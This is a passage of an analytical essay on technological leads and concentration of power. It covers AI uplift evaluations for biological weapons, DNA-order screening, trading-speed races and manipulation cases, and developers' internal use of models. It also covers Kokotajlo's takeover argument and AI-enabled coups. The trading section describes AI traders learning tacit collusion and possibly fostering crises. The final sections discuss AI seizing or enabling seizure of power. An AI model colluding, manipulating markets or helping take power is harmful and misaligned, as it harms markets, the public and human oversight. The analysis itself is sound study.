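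### How Anthropic decides whether a model is too dangerous

Developers usually have to decide how to release a model before anyone could finish a trial like that. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop new weapons of this kind.

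As a precaution, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident that the model has them. This is consistent with the trial, which tested older models and could have missed a moderate effect. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, while the average expert scored 0.22. It also passed Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two longer tasks about planning how to obtain a virus.

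For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on people. It asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist on protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had one, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that AI can replace some expertise, though there were only five teams and the exercise went no further than a written plan.

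Anthropic's science fellows had less success when they tried to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1, and graders found their plans only marginally feasible. The model tended to produce optimistic plans, some with figures that were guesses or wrong by a factor of ten, and it corrected them only when someone objected. Experts noticed these mistakes more often than others. The same problem had hurt the novices in the trial, and it was one of Anthropic's reasons for judging that the model had not reached CB-2.

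Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion in September, assigning the model CB-1 as a precaution but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses.

Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise on bacteriophages, in which graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, up from 8.4 days for teams using Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

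Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, agrees with the decision but doubts the method. Each model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic does not say how much better a model would have to do to cross the threshold. Someone may eventually find a way around the models' typical failures, and tests that show only gradual progress might not reveal the resulting jump in capability beforehand.

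That doubt seems justified, especially since so few people judge the risk. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* also agrees with Anthropic's verdict on that model, but notes that the verdict may rest on fewer than ten experts and that no outside body checked it. The review adds that human participants in one automated test probably had two to ten times the resources Anthropic allowed the model, which could make the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic also writes its own thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the year's policy changes.

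A model can be dangerous without reaching CB-2. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, calls the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones and concludes that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These could include governments. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), American intelligence agencies believe several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states have laboratories and trained staff, so they could use both design tools and advisers better than the novices in Boston.

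### A vaccine is not a patch

The offence–defence balance is different in biology because defenders cannot protect people as quickly as they can fix software. Once Microsoft has written a fix for Windows, it can send copies to millions of computers within hours. A new vaccine takes longer because its maker has to test it on volunteers and manufacture it, health workers have to give it to people, and those people then need time to develop immunity.

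Design took up little of the time needed to develop and deploy Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain began vaccinating the public, with a different vaccine, in December. By then countries had reported about 1.5 million deaths, even though this was the fastest vaccine development in history. An AI that designed a perfect vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days of those eleven months. AI might save more time elsewhere, such as in planning trials or running factories, but people's immune systems would still take time to respond to a vaccine.

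A head start also helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. The companies in Project Glasswing could use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their products before anyone attacked. Even with an equally good model, biologists could not list every virus that someone might make and vaccinate the world against each one. They could prepare vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, which would shorten the wait for a vaccine after an attack.

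Some defences work even if nobody knows which weapon an attacker will use. Cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and monitoring sewage for unfamiliar viruses would also help against natural outbreaks. Defenders have one advantage they lack in computer security, because the police have more time to notice a weapon that takes months of laboratory work than a program that runs in an afternoon.

### Screening DNA orders

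People who want to turn a digital genetic sequence into real DNA often order it from a specialist company. Many of these companies compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and, if they find a match, check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Members of an industry group that has agreed to these checks say they account for about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA to order.

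Design tools exposed a weakness in this system. Proteins with quite different sequences can do the same job, so a tool might rewrite a dangerous protein until it no longer resembles anything in a database. Researchers led by Microsoft used freely available tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins on a computer. They ran the variants through four screening programs, which missed many of them.

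The researchers told the DNA companies and the makers of the screening software about the weakness before publishing in October 2025. The updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers made none of the proteins, so they could not say how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful. An update could address the weakness because it was in the software.

General-purpose models are not yet reliable at designing DNA that would pass screening and still work. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on this task, the model met all the criteria for one virus out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a high score would mean the DNA works.

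Better screening software doesn't help when DNA sellers don't screen their orders. In 2024 the American government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that do, but an executive order in May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace the policy. The policy also didn't cover privately funded buyers. A law requiring screening by every seller, and by the makers of machines that let laboratories produce their own DNA, would close more of the gap. Honest customers would spend some extra time and money, but losing access to design tools would burden them much more.

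### Vetted scientists and restricted data

Filters on general-purpose models block more legitimate work because dangerous and useful biology often look the same. Scientists have to grow a disease-causing organism to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its filters sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. An August update cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly by letting ordinary medical and educational questions through. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, which made it unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

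It is unclear how much ability the diversion removes. The replacement, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.55 on the virology test, compared with 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. Either the test misses an important difference between the models, or much of the protection comes from other safeguards.

Trusted access programmes give scientists stronger AI abilities after checking who they are. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical research organisations to apply for the less restricted Mythos. In *Trusted access for biology research*, OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, employer and authority to apply, and to show that the research fits their institution's mission. OpenAI also considers an institution's biosafety and security controls, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

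These checks work better against strangers than against insiders. In 2001, letters containing lethal bacteria killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, though the suspect died before any trial. Such a person could probably have met all of OpenAI's requirements. The checks may also exclude independent researchers and small laboratories in poor countries, even though those countries need vaccines and treatments as much as any other.

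None of this covers design tools that people can download. Some biosecurity researchers want developers to assess how new tools could be misused before publishing them, and to keep the riskiest ones on their own computers, where only vetted users can run them. Others would restrict the data instead. They would sort it into levels of risk, similar to the biosafety levels used for laboratories, and require checks only for access to the most dangerous fraction.

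The data proposal would affect fewer scientists than limits on whole classes of tools, but it comes late. Public databases already contain the genomes of most known human viruses, and anyone with suitable data and enough skill could further train an open-weight model such as Evo on what its developers left out. Restricting unpublished experimental results would do more good, particularly those that explain what makes a virus dangerous. Vaccine designers need some of these results, so whoever controlled access would have to approve legitimate requests quickly, especially during an outbreak.

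## Trading firms with faster or better algorithms

A technical lead is easier to measure in stock trading than in biology or hacking because exchanges record every order. Researchers can see which firm was ahead, by how much, and what the lead was worth. Trading firms have competed for decades to build computers that react slightly sooner and programs that predict prices slightly better, so regulators have had time to respond.

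### Races to an outdated price

Suppose someone is offering 200 shares on an exchange at £10.00 when related prices elsewhere jump, so that the shares are now worth £10.01. Firms A and B see the jump at the same moment, and both send orders to buy. A's order arrives five microseconds (millionths of a second) before B's. The exchange handles orders one at a time, so A buys all 200 shares and can sell them for a profit of £2, while B gets nothing. The seller tried to cancel the offer but was too late, and has lost the £2 that A gained.

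Firm B was almost as fast as firm A, yet A took the whole profit rather than slightly more than half. If B overtakes A next month, the whole profit moves to B. Each firm therefore has a reason to spend heavily on becoming slightly faster, for example by building microwave links between cities or renting space for its computers next to the exchange's.

Economists call this latency arbitrage. It is hard to study because ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so researchers can see A's purchase but not B's attempt. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, avoided this problem with the help of Britain's financial regulator, which used its legal powers to obtain all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The 2.2 billion messages covered the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

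There was about one race a minute in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Some races were much slower, which raised the average gap to 79 microseconds, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021). Races made up 22% of all trading in these companies' shares.

Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six won 82%. The same six also accounted for 87% of the losses, so they were mostly beating one another. In about 4% of races, the winner's order reached the exchange after the loser's, and tiny random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the result. As a group, the six had something like a sector advantage over slower traders, whose outdated offers they regularly traded against, but none of the six had such an advantage over the other five.

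The average race was worth about £2, and winners lost money in about a fifth of races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion) in share trading worldwide. The worldwide figure is rough because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of data from one exchange. Races cost other investors about 50p on a £10,000 trade. Few savers would notice this, but eliminating races would meaningfully reduce large investors' trading costs. International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) mentions studies in which very fast trading also affected companies' financing costs and investment, though not uniformly.

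The London data are more than ten years old, and some firms now compete for much smaller leads. Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, complained to regulators that competitors on the German exchange Eurex were sending malformed data in advance so that their real orders could start sooner. Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that Mosaic's laboratory tests found a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), in which light travels about two metres. That was enough to quadruple a firm's chance of being first. Mosaic claimed the practice could have cost others up to €100 million.

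Mosaic competes with the firms it accused, and a German court rejected its case on procedural grounds without deciding whether Mosaic was right. Eurex denied that the practice broke its rules, but announced that it would count such data towards its message limits from 20 April 2026. Traders called this a ban, while Eurex called it routine maintenance. In a presentation on its trading system, Eurex had acknowledged that its network design gave firms an incentive to send data just to reserve a place in the queue.

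Outside researchers still find it hard to repeat the London study. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined American futures trading, where orders often arrive within microseconds of one another. Races are the leading explanation for this timing, but the public data don't include the failed attempts that would confirm it.

Budish and other economists have proposed ending the races by having the exchange collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Firm A would still be five microseconds faster than firm B, but its speed would almost never matter, and the two would have to compete by offering the seller a better price. Few other fields have a rule that could remove the advantage of a better tool without taking the tool away. Exchanges have been slow to adopt the proposal, partly because they earn money by selling fast connections.

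### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6% in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes. Shares in the consulting company Accenture briefly traded at one cent. In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London, of contributing to this "flash crash".

Sarao was spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He might sell some futures contracts, whose value follows an index of American shares, and then place large fake orders to sell many more. Other traders would expect heavy selling and lower their prices. Sarao could then buy his contracts back more cheaply and cancel the fake orders. One of his programs placed about five fake orders at a time and changed their prices whenever the market moved, to keep them too far from the current price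 for anyone to accept.

In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted using this program more than 3,600 times and making at least $12.9 million from spoofing between 2009 and 2014. On the day of the crash he switched it on about 14 times, and while it was running, its orders made up on average more than 20% of all visible offers to sell. He did not admit in the agreement to causing the crash. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement.

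Eric Aldrich, an economist who studied the crash, told UC Santa Cruz (2016) that the spoofing allegations were "100 percent correct". He and two colleagues still thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every order in the futures market to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices. They mostly blamed an already nervous market and the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which used an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues also described a large automated selling program, and found that the fastest traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell.

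The size of Sarao's profits supports the same conclusion. Peterson (2015), in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?”*, calculated that Sarao earned about $12.50 or less per contract on most of the days Peterson could check. That is the smallest amount by which the price can move, and in the crash the price fell by more than 200 times as much. This isn't conclusive, because a small push on the price may do more damage when buyers are already leaving. Aldrich and colleagues couldn't rule out that Sarao's orders had set off other firms' programs, since nobody outside those firms knows how the programs worked.

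Sarao had no great technical lead, since many other firms could have written the software he paid programmers to write. He profited mainly because he was willing to deceive people with it. If he did trigger the crash, he was able to because the market was fragile, not because his tool was powerful.

### Jane Street's trades in India

Jane Street is an American trading firm with far more money and better technology than Sarao. It earned about $20 billion from trading in 2024, four times the estimated worldwide value of speed races in shares, so most of that must have come from something other than winning races.

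On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, temporarily barred Jane Street from the country's securities markets. Fortune (2025) reports that the firm had made $4.3 billion there in a little over two years, and that SEBI considered $570 million of this unlawful. SEBI had not called the rest, almost 90% of the total, unlawful, though its investigation was still going on.

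The accusation in SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025) concerns Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) says that SEBI objected to trades on 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025. Options on the index, which are contracts whose value depends on it, expired on those days.

According to the regulator, SEBI, Jane Street bought bank shares and related futures in the morning, which pushed up the index. The research network ECGI says these purchases sometimes made up more than 20% of all trading in a security. Meanwhile, the firm built a much larger position in options that would pay if the index fell. Later in the day it sold the shares, and the index dropped. SEBI calculates that on 17 January 2024 Jane Street lost about 0.6 billion rupees on shares and futures but made more than 7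 billion on options.

Jane Street says it was doing ordinary arbitrage. When options imply one price for the index and the shares imply another, a trader can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, which brings the two prices together. SEBI replied that on that January day the options position was about seven times the size of the share purchases, far more than arbitrage would need. This is strong evidence against the whole position being arbitrage, but it doesn't prove manipulation. A firm may lawfully bet that an index will fall, and whether this one broke the law depends largely on why it bought the shares.

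Jane Street deposited the disputed money on 14 July 2025, and SEBI lifted the ban a week later while the case continued. The firm argued to the Securities Appellate Tribunal that SEBI and India's National Stock Exchange had both investigated earlier without finding manipulation, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026). It denied the allegations again in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* (2026) reports that SEBI answered that the firm already had enough documents and should explain its trades.

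In its latest ruling, on 9 December 2026, the tribunal ordered SEBI to give Jane Street missing records of the firm's own trades and anonymised details of the orders on the other side. It refused the firm's request for complaints, surveillance alerts and the regulator's internal discussions, Joshi reports in *SAT directs SEBI to share missing trade logs*. Seventeen months after the ban, nobody has ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

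The alleged scheme also doesn't seem to require unusual technology. In September 2026, SEBI accused two related Indian businesses of distorting prices with futures trades to profit from options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026). The businesses allegedly chose smaller, less traded shares, whose prices take less money to move.

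### Whether AI gives one firm a lasting edge

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, is the best-known example of a lasting edge in trading, and it predates today's AI. It reportedly earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, using statistical programs to find patterns in prices. Its advantage on each trade was tiny. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the firm, as saying the fund was right 50.75% of the time.

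Medallion kept its lead for three decades by guarding its methods closely, much as Bletchley Park did. The firm also limited the fund to around $10 billion and returned profits to its investors, who were mostly its own staff, because larger trades would have moved prices against it. Any trading firm that tries to expand faces this problem, since each purchase raises the price of the next. A program that is excellent at predicting prices can therefore make a few people very rich without letting them take over the market.

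Evidence about newer AI is harder to find because a firm whose model works has good reason to keep it secret. In 2025 Ed deHaan and colleagues reported that a machine-learning model using only public information would have beaten 93% of American mutual fund managers between 1990 and 2020. But the managers were not competing against such models at the time, and deHaan expected much of the advantage to disappear if every investor had one. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that ChatGPT could predict share prices from news headlines, and that the profits from doing so shrank as more people adopted such models.

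AI models did worse in a live contest in autumn 2025. The startup Nof1 gave six leading general-purpose models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about two weeks, and four of them lost 30% or more. The contest is weak evidence about skill because luck matters so much over two weeks, and much stronger models have come out since.

Computing power might make leads last longer, because a rival can copy an idea as soon as it leaks but needs money and time to build a data centre. *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* (McMurray, October 2026) described trading firms competing to have the most computing power for training their own models. But any rich firm can buy the same chips, so this competition seems more likely to favour a handful of large firms, as happened in the London speed races, than to leave one in front.

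### Models that act alike, or learn to manipulate

Supervisors worry more about many firms using models that behave alike than about one firm with a superior model. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. It also suggested that a model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely, without anyone at the firm intending it.

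In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found some early signs of faster trading. Exchange-traded funds that used AI to pick investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while most other actively managed ones took more than a year. The AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which could mean they were selling as a herd, though few such funds existed.

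Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have shown in simulations how AI traders could cooperate without any agreement. Each program learned by trial and error to increase its own profit, and none could communicate with the others. They still learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which kept everyone's profits high. In some markets, they held back because when one program traded more aggressively, the others responded by doing the same. In other markets, early losses had made them all too cautious. This cooperation may be harder to achieve in real markets, which contain many kinds of traders and change constantly.

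Such behaviour would be difficult to punish under American law. Peterson explains that the spoofing ban requires some degree of intent, beyond recklessness. Prosecutors could show what Sarao intended because he had instructed programmers for two years and then misled investigators. If a model discovers spoofing by itself, there may be no such evidence of its owner's intent. European law on market manipulation is easier to apply because it also covers orders that are likely to mislead others, whatever the trader intended.

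### How exchanges and regulators limit the damage

Exchanges can use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast. On the day of the flash crash, the Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover almost immediately. Aldrich and colleagues aren't certain the pause caused the recovery. Some price reports had been running up to 90 seconds late, which may have scared off buyers, and traders learned of the delay around the time of the pause.

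American exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7% in a day, and did so four times in March 2020. But halts can cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders struggled to value the funds while some of the shares in them weren't trading.

Regulators also make firms test their algorithms. In August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers but missed one. Old code on that server sent a flood of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. European rules in force since 2018 require firms to test a trading algorithm before using it, to cap the orders it can send, and to keep a switch that cancels all its orders at once. Such tests might have exposed the flaw in Waddell & Reed's selling program, which adjusted its pace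 to trading volume without regard to price. Testing would be less reliable for an AI that keeps learning, or whose behaviour depends on other firms' AIs.

Surveillance is possible because the exchange knows who placed each order, even though other traders don't. It can still be slow, though. Sarao admitted to spoofing that began in 2009, but the police didn't arrest him until 2015. Surveillance is also harder where trading is scattered. In the United States, the same share can trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so the country has had to build a central database to combine their records.

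Exchanges can also undo some of the harm by cancelling trades, whereas nobody can undo the theft of a medical record or a patient's infection. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, including those at one cent.

Other sectors could copy the duties to test a tool, limit what it may do and keep a way of switching it off, because a government can impose these duties on each developer separately. Halts, surveillance and cancellations are harder to copy because they depend on every trader having to go through an exchange. A company that rents out an AI model can police its own customers in much the same way, but it can't see what they do with a competitor's model. An American regulator, by contrast, can now follow a trader from one exchange to another. A shared record of suspicious customers would give AI companies part of that ability, but it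 would reduce privacy somewhat and wouldn't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

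## AI developers that keep their strongest models to themselves

Internal use is a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, before or instead of releasing it. Nobody outside the company can routinely see what its staff do with an unreleased model. Some internal use is unavoidable, because a company has to test a model before selling it. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI saw early signs that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have what its safety rules call critical hacking abilities. It restricted work on Astra to more secure computers and described these events a month later in *Research acceleration* (2026).

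### Reasons to use a model instead of selling it

Christiano's argument that small groups usually sell a new technology depends on selling it not interfering with using it. With AI it often does interfere, because the chips that run the largest models are scarce, and chips used to serve customers can't run the developer's experiments at the same time. If customers would pay $2,400 for a day of a model's work, but the developer's researchers could use that day to produce an improvement worth $5,000, the developer would lose money by selling it.

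Selling access to a model also helps competitors, who can train their own models on the answers they buy. A public model needs filters against misuse, whereas a company may trust its employees with an unfiltered version. A company can also earn more from some abilities by keeping them private. If the Medallion fund had sold its price predictions, customers trading on them would have moved prices and eliminated the profit.

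Developers also have reason to sell access to their strongest models, because they need revenue to buy chips and because customers discover uses and faults that employees miss. A developer can compromise by using a model internally for a while and then selling it, perhaps with its most dangerous abilities filtered out. This gives the developer a head start over its customers. The length and value of that head start depend on what the developer does with the model in the meantime.

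### What OpenAI's figures measure

Developers have good reason to use their models for AI research, which could improve every later product. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. When given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write the code that serves models to users.

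The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at customer prices, about four times the mid-August figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Even in August, the company's research staff ran agents for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day a person worked.

Spending shows how much researchers use agents, but not how much they gain from them. The 46% gives a rough limit on that gain. If a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and handing one over took no time, the researcher would still do 54% of the work and could finish at most 1.85 times as much as before (1 ÷ 0.54). If such tasks made up half the job, the limit would be 1.3 times. The true gain could be lower because people have to check the agents' work, or higher because agents make it worth running experiments that nobody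 would otherwise have had time for.

The rise since March is also hard to interpret. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks agents do well. If they have instead started delegating harder tasks, the figures understate how much agents have improved. In the data OpenAI published in September, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded. People had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

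The writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the figures from OpenAI's data should calm people who expect AI research to be automated soon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. One forecast implied that by September the best models could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours, with an 80% success rate. The estimate from OpenAI's data was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Some of the requests may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

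None of these numbers shows whether OpenAI's lead is growing, because its main rival may be speeding up just as much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, although more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. To show that its lead is growing, OpenAI would have to compare its unreleased models with the best models other companies have, and do so over time.

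### Ten thousand agents and a famous equation

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer since 2000.

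*OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one person working without sleep. Their computer-checked proof shows that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the Navier-Stokes problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that some of that work used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and says what Buckmaster typed into Codex over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In an open letter three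 days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification and credit.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that a flow can blow up without any outside force. This is a stronger result than a proof that relies on a force, because a mathematician can design the force to drive the fluid towards blow-up. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. They too relied heavily on AI, and computers can check both proofs.

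Two people and their AI tools surpassed OpenAI's result within 11 weeks. That is good evidence against a lasting lead in mathematics, but weaker evidence that outsiders can compete, since Alpöge works for one of the few companies with comparable models. Lambert (2026) observes in *Where I stand on RSI* that only the leading AI developers, particularly OpenAI and Anthropic, run thousands of agents at once. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academics free access to the most advanced models in ChatGPT, which narrows the gap in the quality of tools but probably not in the number of agents people can run. A professor with one good agent is still badly placed to compete with a developer running 10,000 on a problem that many agents can divide up.

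The dispute also matters outside fluid dynamics. A drug company or software firm may type its best unpublished ideas into an AI model, and the model's supplier may be working on the same problem. The supplier could benefit if its employees read what customers typed or if it trained a model on those inputs. It could also benefit from a rumour that a particular approach works, which can save a competitor months even if nobody shares the details.

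Nothing published so far settles who is right about Navier–Stokes. Independent discovery is common, as the history of public-key cryptography shows, and OpenAI's denial may be entirely true, but customers cannot check it. An auditor could partly check it by examining who opened Buckmaster's Codex sessions and which data OpenAI used to train the model. Until a supplier allows such audits, a customer with a very valuable secret has reason to run an open-weight model on its own computers, even if that model is somewhat worse.

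### Can a lead of a few months grow?

A company that uses its best model to do AI research may build an even better model, which speeds up the research again. If this feedback is strong, a small lead could become a large one. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could happen even if AI progress is gradual and many projects take part.

Kokotajlo claims that at several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. A fleet of ironclad steamships, for instance, could have sunk every wooden navy. If AI makes technological progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would become able to take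 over the world through such a lead.

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how a project can get so far ahead without outperforming everyone else combined. Each project either publishes its discoveries, which everyone can then use, or keeps them secret. If company A keeps ten discoveries secret each year and company B keeps eight, A is two ahead after one year and six ahead after three, however many discoveries the rest of the world publishes. The gap grows even faster if having more discoveries also speeds up research. Leaks, spies and sales could close it, but Kokotajlo doubts that people would leak secrets 10 or 100 times as fast just because research had sped up.

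The historical comparison is weaker than the model, partly because Kokotajlo compares countries, while most AI developers are companies. A shipyard sent back from 1910 to 1880 would have had far better designs than its rivals, but no navy. When a new type of warship appeared, other countries with good shipyards soon built their own.

Christiano argued that a company that refuses to sell its technology should fall behind, because competitors that sell theirs can spend the money on more research. This matters most if progress depends on computing power, energy and data, as Christiano thought, rather than on a few brilliant people exchanging ideas. A project would need to control a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined, and by then it would look more like an alliance of states than a company. Christiano accepted that a major power might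 pull ahead of the others.

Kokotajlo replied that investors and rich parent companies can fund a project for years without profits, but conceded that in an economy growing extremely fast, the people who could fund the leading project one year might be comparatively poor a few years later. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, saw that a company could sell what its technology does while hiding how it works, as Google does with its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic have done roughly this. They earn billions from their models' answers and keep many of their research methods secret, so they don't face the choice between money and secrecy that Christiano described. I think this is the most important way events have favoured Kokotajlo's side.

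The newest evidence on the feedback comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

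Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests more mundane explanations than Anthropic pulling away from other developers. For example, the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

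Faster progress could also have causes other than AI assistance. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that the change seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Mythos Preview had the best-documented lead of 2026, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed the model's gains to human research and withheld the details. The lead seems to have come from a secret discovery by people, which fits Kokotajlo's model of hoarding but not the idea that AI feedback was already widening the gap.

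If AI does speed up research, a lead can become more dangerous without getting longer. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B, and any company with a model as good as A's current one can do research twice as fast. B needs six months to reach that point. In that time, A makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, which doubles its lead in capability. B can now work twice as fast too, so it still needs only six months to reach A's new level. Anyone who measures the lead in months would therefore miss the wider gap.

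In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but won't cause a sudden takeoff, and that two or perhaps three companies are becoming an oligopoly. Christiano has become much more worried about speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. That fear is about AI escaping everyone's control, so it doesn't affect the objection that a company which hoards its technology will run short of money.

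### Secret loyalties and seizures of power

People could also use a growing lead in AI against their own government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a handful of people, such as a company's leaders or a head of state, seize political power. Their argument depends on AI replacing the people whose cooperation coups have always needed. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament, whereas AI systems might carry out such an order.

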